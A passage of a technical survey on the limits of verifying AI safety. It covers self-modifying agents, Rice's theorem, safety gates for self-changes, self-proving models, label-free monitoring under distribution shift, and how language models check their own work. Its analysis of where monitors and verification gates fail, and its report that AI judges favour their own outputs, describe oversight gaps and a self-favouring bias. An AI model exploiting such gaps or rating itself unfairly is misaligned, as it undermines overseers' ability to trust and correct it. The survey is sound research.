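*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires even less, only approximate trust in a successor for a limited period. That may be enough if someone outside the system checks it again before the period ends.

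Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, would rewrite its own code whenever it proved that a change was useful. Recent self-modifying coding agents change their code without such a proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe agents that edit their own code and favour versions with higher scores on programming benchmarks. The paper reports that these scores poorly match a version's potential to improve further. The Löbian obstacle does not limit such agents, but a benchmark score does not guarantee safety either.

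### Rice's theorem and programs designed for verification

An outside checker does not have to prove its own soundness, but it has limits too. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose the property is "never requests a speed above 2 m/s", and let X be any program. An engineer can write a controller that runs X and, if X finishes, requests 3 m/s. This controller has the property exactly when X runs forever. A checker that was right about every controller could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

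The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A program with one kilobyte of memory and no outside input has at most 2⁸¹⁹² states, so a checker could in principle run it until it finished or repeated a state. But 2⁸¹⁹² has over two thousand digits, so this method has little practical value.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves the related result that no universal certifier can identify which self-modifications are improvements. The standard reply to such theorems is that engineers only need to verify one particular program, which they can design to be easy to verify. Suppose the last line of the robot's motor software replaces any request above 2 m/s with 2 m/s. An engineer can prove the speed limit from that line alone, even if the planner above it is an enormous neural network that changes every night.

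The reply correctly answers the objection from Rice's theorem. A checker that rejects every program it can't prove safe never accepts an unsafe one, though it does reject some safe ones. Lim and colleagues describe proofs about open-source software that show the method works on real code. It is difficult, however, to find a property that designers can enforce in this way. A speed limit is easy to enforce because it concerns a single number. No equivalent last line of code can enforce "never gives a patient harmful advice", and the network that produces the advice was not designed to be easy to analyse.

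### Three impossibility papers from 2026

#### Self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next. By the extended theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged.

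The theorem assumes that what the next version computes depends only on what the current one computes, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe, and that Φ keeps it unsafe. Under these assumptions, whether Φ preserves a program's safety status depends only on what the program computes. Φ preserves the status of some programs but not others, so Rice's theorem applies.

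Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even when the current version is safe, does not follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. A program there is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update rule Φ removes its outputs for every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all of them. The undecidability comes from programs whose current safety is unknown. The conclusion does hold for some other update rules, such as one that lets a system hand control to any program, because checking the successor is then as hard as checking an arbitrary program.

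Another theorem concerns checkers that test a system on a finite set of inputs and accept it if its behaviour on them looks right. For any such checker, there is a sequence of versions of the system that pass every check but misbehave on other inputs. This is a fair warning about testing, but the paper also claims that any checker that finishes in finite time covers only a limited part of a system's behaviour. That is false for checkers that read code, which can cover infinitely many inputs, as the one-line proof of the speed limit does.

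That claim also supports the paper's argument against having one AI supervise another. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A small, fixed proof checker stops this regress for the properties it can check.

According to the paper, limiting Φ to a few permitted changes can mean that the theorem no longer applies to a system, though the system is then less able to improve itself. Developers can also stop the system after each change and check it again. The result is therefore relevant to an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction, and is a reason not to deploy one.

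#### Complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single decisions. A string x records a system's input, its output and the policy it must follow. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so a long random string has a high K.

The theorem is that, for any sound formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. Suppose there were such proofs for arbitrarily large n. A short program could then search for one and print the x it mentions. The length of this program grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be shorter than n. But then K(x) would be less than n, contradicting the proof.

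Hasan also assumes that a substantial fraction of all strings comply with the policy, so compliant strings can be arbitrarily complex. Hasan infers from this and the theorem that no fixed verifier can certify all complex compliant cases. But the theorem excludes only proofs of the combined statement, and the part that can't be proved is K(x) > n. For example, if x contains the robot's speed and braking along with a million random digits of camera noise, a checker can confirm with one line of arithmetic that the stopping distance is below 2 m. It can't prove that the noise is incompressible, but confirming the stopping distance doesn't require that proof.

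The inference therefore fails wherever a computer can work out whether an output complies, as it can for many engineering rules. Hasan suggests attaching a proof to each output as a remedy. This is good advice, but it would also fail if the inference were right, because Hasan defines certification as the existence of such a proof.

#### Gates for self-modification

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. At step n, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, the true positive rate. Scrivens wants the sum of the δₙ to be finite, which bounds the total risk, and the sum of the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

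Suppose that safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features that the gate examines, so that wherever safe changes occur with some probability, unsafe ones do too. Then

TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

where C and β are constants and β is less than 1. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, and the two distributions stay fixed and similar enough for a suitable β to exist, the sum of the TPRₙ is finite. Tightening the gate against bad changes eventually shuts out nearly all the good ones.

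Scrivens also calculates a limit for a finite number of steps. With a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, δ can be one in a million at each step. If the gate's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a threshold that strict accepts about 87 of every million safe changes. A verifier that could prove half of the safe changes safe would accept 500,000 of every million.

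Scrivens' verifier relies on a safety margin. Suppose the robot's controller leaves a margin of 0.5 m, and engineers prove that changing its parameters by a distance d changes the stopping distance by at most 10d metres. Every change smaller than 0.05 is then safe, so the verifier can accept all of them with no risk. The verifier still sorts changes into accepted and rejected, as a classifier does. The theorem does not apply to it because no change within 0.05 of the original controller is unsafe, which makes the overlap assumption false there. The method depends on proving that such a region exists.

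*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested both kinds of gate on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 classifiers failed, including networks that had classified every training example correctly. The margin-based gate accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe.

The comparison is less favourable to the margin-based gate than it looks, because the gate was tested on much smaller changes. The classifiers judged random changes with a typical size of 0.01 × √240, or about 0.15, while the gate's 500 changes were about thirty times smaller. The safe region had a radius of only 0.0073, so the gate would have rejected practically all of the changes the classifiers judged. A system can travel further by moving from one safe region to the next, but each move requires a new full safety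 check.

Scrivens also applied the method to a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and detected no violations in 200 training steps. That result depends on estimated rather than proved constants, and Scrivens acknowledges that it does not test whether the underlying safety check is adequate.

The theorem is a good argument against relying indefinitely on a classifier that never gets better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. It does not apply to developers who make a limited number of changes and examine each one thoroughly. The alternative also makes an assumption about the environment, since its margin holds only under the stated operating conditions. On the wet floor the robot has no margin, so the safe region disappears.

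### Models that prove each answer

Proving each of a system's answers correct is a more modest aim than proving the whole system safe. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove the correctness of their answers to an outside verifier.

1. The model receives an input x and gives an answer y.
2. The verifier, an efficient program that people have written for this task and proved reliable, sends the model a question about y.
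3. The model replies, and the exchange continues for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The verifier accepts or rejects y.

The verifier must be complete and sound. Completeness means that some honest prover can always get it to accept a correct answer. Soundness means that, for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can get it to accept with a probability above a small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code.

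The task in the experiment was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 240 and 46 the answer is 2, and the model can prove it by supplying −9 and 47. The verifier checks that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that −9 × 240 + 47 × 46 = 2. Any common divisor of 240 and 46 must also divide this sum, so it can't be larger than 2. An answer of 4 would fail because 4 does not divide 46, and an answer of 1 would fail because every sum of multiples of 240 and 46 is even. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this task, so s is 0, and the verifier needs only one message from the model.

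A small model trained on answers with proofs proved 60.3% of its answers. When the training data also included intermediate steps of the calculation, the figure rose to 96.0%. That model's answers were correct 98.6% of the time, so it gave some correct answers that it couldn't prove.

Soundness is a property of the verifier alone. It is defined over every possible prover, so it does not depend on the model's training or parameters. If a saboteur replaced the model, the verifier would reject more answers but would be no more likely to accept a wrong one. Soundness also holds under distribution shift because it covers every input, whereas the 96% is an average over a particular range of inputs and could fall sharply on others. If the verifier accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, at least a fraction β − s of all the model's answers are correct.

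The method works only for tasks where someone can define a correct answer precisely and write a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that such systems depend on hand-crafted verifiers, and explores learned ones instead. Amit and colleagues also have to train a separate model for each task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which human verifiers don't always do.

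### Facts that do not follow from the code

A self-proving model could prove to a verifier that the robot's stopping distance is 1.5 m, but given the same inputs, it would prove the same figure for a wet corridor.

Suppose two robots have the same code and memory, and neither has taken a measurement yet, but one is in a dry corridor and the other is in a wet one. The first will stop in time and the second won't. Anything that follows from the code alone is true of both robots, so "this robot will stop in time" does not follow from the code. In the schema of Li and colleagues, even a perfect self-proof would establish only the guarantee about the model, not that assumption A holds.

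This limit applies even to very simple programs and is not caused by Gödel's theorem. Neither a stronger proof system nor an independent checker that reads the same code would remove it. To tell the two corridors apart, the robot needs information about the floor, either from its own sensors or from someone who has seen the cleaner.

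## What a system can tell about changed conditions from its own data

Suppose engineers give the robot a camera and a classifier, a program that sorts pictures of the floor ahead into "slippery" and "good grip". The robot slows down when the classifier outputs "slippery". After a month in a new building, the robot has thousands of pictures, but nobody has measured which of those floors were really slippery. Statisticians call the true answer for an input its label, so these pictures are unlabelled. They can show that floors look different from before, but they are much less informative about how often the classifier is now wrong.

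### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a picture and y the true state of the floor. The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which we can write as p(x) p(y|x) or as p(y) p(x|y). Here p(y|x) is the probability of the floor's state given the picture, and p(x|y) is the probability of the picture given the floor's state. Different factors in these products can change.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Robot example |
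|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs (covariate shift) | p(x) | p(y\|x) | The new building has more marble, but marble is as slippery as it was |
| In the frequency of outcomes (label shift) | p(y) | p(x\|y) | In a rainy month more floors are wet, but wet floors look as they always did |
| In the relation between input and outcome (concept shift) | p(y\|x) | Possibly p(x) | The cleaners switch to a polish that makes floors slippery but leaves them looking dry |

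The kind of change matters because the same pictures can lead to different conclusions. For simplicity, suppose every floor looks either shiny or dull. In the old building, the engineers photographed 1,000 floors and tested the grip of each.

| | Shiny | Dull |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 180 | 20 |
| Good grip | 120 | 680 |

The classifier outputs "slippery" for shiny floors and "good grip" for dull ones, which was correct for 860 of the 1,000 floors, or 86%. In the new building, 600 of every 1,000 floors are shiny, twice the old share, and nobody has tested them.

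If only the inputs have shifted, a shiny floor is still slippery 60% of the time, and a dull one still has good grip about 97% of the time. The classifier is right about 360 shiny floors and 389 dull ones, so its accuracy has fallen to 75%. If only the frequency of outcomes has shifted, slippery floors still look shiny 90% of the time, and floors with good grip 15% of the time, so 600 floors look shiny when 600 are slippery (0.9 × 600 + 0.15 × 400 = 600). The classifier is right about 540 slippery floors and 340 with good grip, so its accuracy has risen to 88%.

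*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with inputs from two bell curves. A method that estimates the error correctly under one of two kinds of shift gets it wrong under the other, and it's impossible to tell from the unlabelled data which kind has happened.

### Two buildings with the same pictures

The gap can be even wider if the relation between input and outcome may change. For example, the robot might take exactly the same 1,000 pictures in two buildings. In building A, the classifier classifies 950 floors correctly. In building B, the cleaners have put the new polish on 350 of the floors that the classifier correctly labels "good grip" in building A. Those floors look the same but are slippery, so the classifier gets only 600 right.

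A monitor that receives no labels can use only the pictures, the classifier's outputs and internal calculations, and the old training data, all of which are the same in both buildings. It therefore produces the same estimate, a, in both. The distances from a to 95% and to 60% add up to at least 35 points, so the estimate is wrong by at least 17.5 points in at least one building. A monitor that always outputs 77.5% achieves this minimum, with an error of 17.5 points in both buildings.

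A better algorithm or a million more pictures would not change the result. Randomising the monitor would not help either, because its estimates would have the same distribution in both buildings, so its average error would still be at least 17.5 points in one of them. The two robots with identical code in the previous section had not yet taken any measurements, but this limit applies even to a robot with a working camera and unlimited pictures.

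Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with complete knowledge of the old distribution p(x, y) and the new input distribution p(x), one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible p(y|x) for the new conditions. They conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier. For example, suppose a method could give the true accuracy of any classifier in the new building. An engineer could apply it to two classifiers that differ only in their output for shiny floors, then use the difference in accuracy to work out how many shiny floors are slippery.

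This worst-case argument applies only where both buildings are possible. If engineers know that the cleaners have not changed their products, they may be able to rule out building B, but they would have learned this from the cleaners, not from the pictures.

A few labels are also enough to tell the two buildings apart. Suppose someone picks 20 of the photographed floors at random, tests their grip, and concludes that this is building A if the classifier was right about at least 17. The chance of a wrong conclusion is about 1.6% in either building. Repeated testing on live data calls for sequential tests, which limit the overall rate of false alarms.

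### Bounds on the error after a shift

If the error itself is out of reach, a guaranteed ceiling on it would still be useful. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard one. Let S be the old conditions (the source), T the new ones (the target), and h a classifier from some class H of candidates. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ div(S, T) + λ

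- ε_T(h) is the error rate of h under the new conditions, which is what the engineers want to know.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate under the old conditions. They can estimate this from the old labelled data, and for the robot it is 0.14.
- div(S, T) measures how far the inputs have moved. For each pair of classifiers in H, one takes the change between S and T in how often the two disagree, and div(S, T) is twice the largest such change. It requires no labels.
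- λ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in H can achieve. To compute it, one needs labels from the new conditions.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Wherever h is wrong in the new building, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. That rate is at most ½ div(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the old building.
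3. Wherever they disagreed in the old building, one of them was wrong. So they disagreed there at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).
4. Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

If floors are only shiny or dull, H can contain all four possible classifiers: those that label every floor slippery, none of them, only the shiny ones, or only the dull ones. Two classifiers that differ only on shiny floors disagree on 30% of the old floors and 60% of the new ones, so ½ div(S, T) is 0.30. The table applies the bound to the two shifts above and to a third, in which a new varnish gives every shiny floor good grip and a film of detergent makes every dull one slippery.

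| What has changed | ε_S(h) | ½ div(S, T) | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Only the frequency of outcomes | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| The relation between look and grip | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The two measurable terms add up to 0.44 in every row, while the actual error ranges from 0.12 to 1. Leaving out λ would therefore give an upper bound of 44% on the error of a classifier that is wrong about every floor. Ben-David and colleagues consider a small λ the most relevant case. This is reasonable for their example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, since people mostly agree about what is spam, but it is still an assumption about the new user.

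The measurable terms also have practical problems. To estimate div(S, T), one can mix old and new pictures and train a second classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the larger the divergence. With a finite number of pictures, the bound needs an extra term for sampling error, which depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination. For a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 pictures from each building, the extra term is about 0.2 at 95% confidence. Large neural networks have a far higher VC dimension, so the bound can easily exceed 1 and become useless.

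*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) tightens the part that engineers can measure by replacing the first two terms with a single one. The new term is the largest value, over all classifiers f in H, of the rate at which h and f disagree on the new inputs minus f's error on the old data. For the robot's classifier, this gives 0.40 instead of 0.44. The term λ remains, and Stavropoulos notes that it is unavoidable in the worst case and that engineers generally can't estimate it without labels from the new conditions.

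### A bound from sensitivity and distance

A different approach is to assume that the relation between input and outcome has not changed, and then to calculate everything else. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, give the bound

R_new ≤ R_old + ρL

R is the average loss, where the loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for each answer. The transport distance is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to match the new ones, and ρ is an upper limit on it. L is a Lipschitz bound like the earlier ones on neural networks, but it limits how fast the loss changes with the input. It is the product of a bound on how fast the output changes with the input and a bound on how fast the loss changes with the output. If every floor in the new building is 0.05 brighter on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 2, the average loss should rise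 by at most 0.1. This approach is attractive because verification tools can compute L from a network's weights, and ρ comes from unlabelled pictures.

The paper's counterexample shows what can happen without the assumption. A predictor always outputs 0. Every label is 0 under the old conditions and 1 under the new ones, although the inputs have hardly changed. The average loss therefore rises from 0 to 1.

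The bound also fails in some cases where the relation has not changed. Suppose a classifier outputs "good grip" for every picture. Its output never varies, so L is 0, and the bound implies that its loss can't rise. Suppose also that in both buildings all wet floors are slippery and no dry floors are, but 1% of the floors in the old building were wet and 99% of those in the new one are. The classifier's error rate rises from 1% to 99%. The proof compares the expected loss at two different inputs and wrongly assumes that the outcomes have the same probabilities at both. Here one input can be a picture of a wet floor, which is always slippery, and the other a picture of a dry floor, which never is.

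The bound becomes correct if L also covers how fast the probability of a slippery floor changes between similar pictures. That rate is a fact about floors, so no tool can compute it from the network's weights, and unlabelled pictures don't contain it. Ben-David's bound also depends on a quantity that can't be determined without labels, though a different one.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A simpler monitor would only flag pictures unlike those in the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, without estimating the error. The robot could then slow down when it encounters one. This is difficult because the monitor has to learn from familiar inputs alone, since nobody can collect the unfamiliar ones in advance.

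Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Detection is not learnable if the two distributions may overlap. Suppose the same grey carpet occurs both in the old building and among the unfamiliar floors. Whether the detector should flag it depends on how common unfamiliar floors are, which the training data don't show.

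Detection can be impossible even if the training distribution and the new one never overlap. Any finite set of training pictures leaves gaps, and a picture that falls in a gap could come from either distribution. Fang and colleagues prove this for classes of detectors with finite VC dimension that can accept infinitely many inputs, as is usual with neural networks. Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to detectors of any kind in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). It holds even if the amount of training data needed may depend on the distribution and so cannot be stated in advance.

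Garov and Chaudhuri also find that detection works if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are separated by a known minimum distance. If every unfamiliar floor differs from every familiar one by more than 2 on some scale of texture, the detector can accept any picture within 2 of a training picture and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar floor, and its false alarms become rarer as the training pictures cover more of the range of familiar floors. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, engineers can calculate beforehand how much data they need. Detection also works if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap and one of the two has a smooth probability density.

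These conditions help explain why detectors do well on standard benchmarks, where unfamiliar images often differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. The conditions are much less likely to hold for the robot's main hazard, wet tiles, because a thin film of water changes the picture of a familiar tile very little. As a result, no useful minimum distance separates images of wet tiles from images of dry ones.

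Even a perfect detector would only identify unfamiliar pictures, while the engineers need to know whether the robot can still brake safely. It would raise an alarm over a new carpet on which the robot brakes well, and it would accept the floors with the new polish because their pictures are familiar.

### Classifiers that can abstain

Detection is easier when the program has a batch of the new inputs and has to flag only those on which its answer might be wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses this to build classifiers with a guarantee that holds under any shift in the inputs. To keep that guarantee, the classifiers sometimes abstain.

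One of their examples is a rule that holds only within a single unknown interval. Suppose the robot's brakes work only within one range of temperatures, and that in tests they worked at 5, 12, 20 and 30 °C and failed at −10 and 45 °C. They must then work everywhere from 5 to 30 °C and fail at −10 °C and below and at 45 °C and above. A classifier that gives those answers and abstains at all other temperatures is never wrong, even if the weather changes, but it would abstain every day during a heatwave with daily temperatures of 35 °C.

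That is why the guarantee bounds an unusual sum. With high probability, the share of old inputs on which the classifier abstains plus the share of new inputs on which it gives a wrong answer is at most ε. The only limit on how often it abstains on new inputs is that this rate can exceed the rate on old inputs by at most the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to the same event.

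For more complicated rules, their algorithm works roughly as follows.

1. Train a classifier h on the old labelled data.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the old inputs but often disagrees with it on the new ones.
3. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat until the search finds no such classifier.

The algorithm works because the true rule belongs to the class and agrees with h on nearly all of the old inputs. If h were often wrong on the remaining new inputs, the true rule would often disagree with it there, and the search would have found a classifier of the kind it was designed to find. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A variant of the algorithm reached high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were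 capitals.

The guarantee holds only if the true rule is in the class and has not changed. If the best rule in the class is wrong about a fraction η of inputs both before and after the shift, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. The algorithm also needs its batch of new inputs in advance. A robot that has to choose its speed before the next corner has no such batch, though it could process each day's pictures overnight. The search in step 2 can also take impractically long, even for simple classes.

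The robot can drop to its fallback speed of 1 m/s whenever the classifier abstains. The abstention guarantee is probably the most useful one in this section when the inputs shift, because abstaining too often slows the robot instead of causing a collision. The guarantee fails completely with the new polish, because the rule itself has changed.

### Learners that test for shift

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) define a learner that receives labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs, then accepts or rejects the batch as a whole. If it accepts, it must output a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the new inputs (soundness). If the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept (completeness). The learner must meet both requirements with high probability.

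Their main method compares moments, which are averages of products of the input's features. For the robot's pictures, these could be the average brightness, the average squared brightness, and the average of brightness times gloss. If the moments of the new inputs, up to some degree, differ noticeably from those of the training distribution, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as its classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. So if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. The method applies to rules that lie between two polynomials that are close together, including linear rules and small decision trees.

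A second test applies to linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The training data narrow down the possible weights, but the remaining candidates still disagree on some region of inputs. The learner checks whether only a few of the new inputs fall into that region.

Neither test requires an assumption about the new inputs, but both require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. The labels also have to follow the same rule before and after conditions change. If no rule in the class is perfect, the certified error rate includes a multiple of λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid such a term. In the third row of the earlier table, λ was 0.60, so a certificate there would be useless, and the learner could not detect this.

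Rejection also carries little information. The learner must accept if nothing has changed, but it may reject after any change, even a harmless one.

Computation limits where the method can be used. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The fastest applies to networks with one hidden layer, whereas the networks in current AI systems have dozens of layers, and it needs training inputs that are bounded and well behaved. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that with arbitrary training inputs, testing a whole batch is computationally as hard as abstaining input by input, and that both are probably intractable even for linear rules. The paper also shows that linear rules become tractable if the learner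 can request labels for inputs of its choice before it receives the new inputs.

*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes testable algorithms as "self-certifying" in some sense, because they check whether their own assumptions hold. This is the closest the theory comes to a system that verifies its own safety in a changed environment. The description is fair for assumptions about the inputs, but an algorithm that receives no new labels can't check its assumption that the old labels still apply to those inputs.

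### How confidence behaves under shift

Most deployed classifiers output a confidence with each answer, a number between 0 and 1. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier therefore estimates its accuracy without labels.

In the old building, a calibrated classifier would predict "slippery" for shiny floors with a confidence of 0.60, and "good grip" for dull ones with a confidence of about 0.97. In the new building, where 60% of the floors are shiny, its average confidence is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.97, or about 75%. This equals its true accuracy if only the inputs have shifted. If only the frequency of outcomes has shifted, its true accuracy is 88%, and with the varnish and the detergent it is zero.

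Real networks also do badly when only the inputs shift, because their confidence on unusual pictures is often wrong. Ovadia and colleagues established this in a 2019 comparison, which Garg and colleagues cite for the observation that networks calibrated on one set of data are seldom calibrated on another. The table gives Garg and colleagues' 2022 measurements of the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and the true accuracy of an image classifier. Temperature scaling is a standard correction that rescales the network's outputs by a single number, chosen on the old data to make confidence match accuracy.

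| Change in the images | Average confidence | Same, after temperature scaling | Garg and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with added blur, noise and similar damage | 24.6 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images from a real-world benchmark | 33.5 | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Animals and other living things, same varieties as in training | 18.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Animals and other living things, new varieties | 35.7 | 26.1 | 11.4 |

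The method in the last column uses a confidence threshold. If the classifier labeled 86% of the old images correctly, the engineer finds the confidence level that 86% of those images exceed. The share of new images that exceed the same level is the estimate of the new accuracy. The method works well in the first three rows, so estimates without labels can succeed despite the two-building argument. In many ordinary shifts, the relation between confidence and correctness changes only moderately. New varieties are harder, such as poodles for a network that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels. On a similar test with objects instead of living things, the estimate was off by 18 points. Garg and colleagues also describe a shift in which the method overestimates accuracy, and they stress that every method of this kind must fail on some shifts.

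*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) tested selective labelling, in which a program accepts a classifier's answers only when confidence is high enough to keep the share of wrong labels below a target. The test used photographs with altered brightness. As the alteration grew stronger, the program could accept fewer answers, but the share of wrong labels among those it accepted changed little. Confidence should fall in this way as conditions get worse. The result covers one fairly small network and one mild kind of change, and the method's formal guarantee does not extend to shifted data.

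Medical systems have failed under changes that look just as mild. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which networks that detect polyps found significantly fewer of them after a change of hospital or lighting, and in which a system for diagnosing skin cancer did poorly on skin tones that were rare in its training data. The paper proposes monitoring stand-ins for performance that need no labels, such as a network's uncertainty. It suggests testing such a monitor by artificially altering some inputs to see whether it raises an alarm. That is a sensible test for changes in lighting, which alter the picture. It can't show whether the monitor would respond to the new polish, because the polish doesn't change the pictures of the floors.

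## How well trained AI models check themselves

A language model that rereads its own answer has much the same problem as the robot's floor classifier in the new building. Nobody has told it which of its answers were right, and whatever led it to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right the second time. Experiments have tested whether rereading helps anyway, and the results have changed a good deal since 2023.

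### From failed self-correction to checked proofs

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for mistakes, and then answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% over two rounds, as it changed 7.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong.

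Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% with this help, but a deployed model doesn't have access to the correct answers.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, compared GPT-4's checks of its own answers with checks by an ordinary program. In one task, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. It succeeded on 16% of the graphs at the first attempt. When it criticised its own colourings and tried again, success fell to 2%, because it often rejected correct ones. When the program did the checking, success rose to nearly 40%. Detailed feedback made little difference, so most of the gain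 came from reliably rejecting incorrect colourings.

These results are for GPT-4 and are now dated. Developers have since trained models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, and such models often recheck their work unprompted. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, then gave the same model a different prompt to check the proof strictly. The model revised the proof until it passed this check several times. The method solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three leading models of the time. Choosing the best of 32 attempts had earned the same models between 21% and 38% of the marks.

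Some models can now correct their own work, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case because an examiner can find a gap in a proof by reading it, which isn't how anyone would find out whether a floor is wet.

Models also appear to overlook mistakes in their own text that they can see elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a model's own partial answer or in the user's message. The 14 models had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, roughly the share of errors they could correct for the user but left in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the effect, so the models could already spot the errors but did not use that ability in the original context. These models had no special training in extended reasoning, so the figure is probably too high for newer ones.

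Formal proof largely avoids the problem. ByteDance's Seed-Prover (2025), which also proved five of the six Olympiad problems, revises its proofs in response to error messages from Lean, a proof checker. Lean rejects a faulty proof even if the model finds it convincing. OSS-Verify's very large software proofs and the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues also rely on a trained model to search for proofs and a program with no learned components to check them.

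### Self-preference and shared errors

Most answers can't be checked with a proof checker, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher even where human readers saw no difference in quality. GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those written by people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

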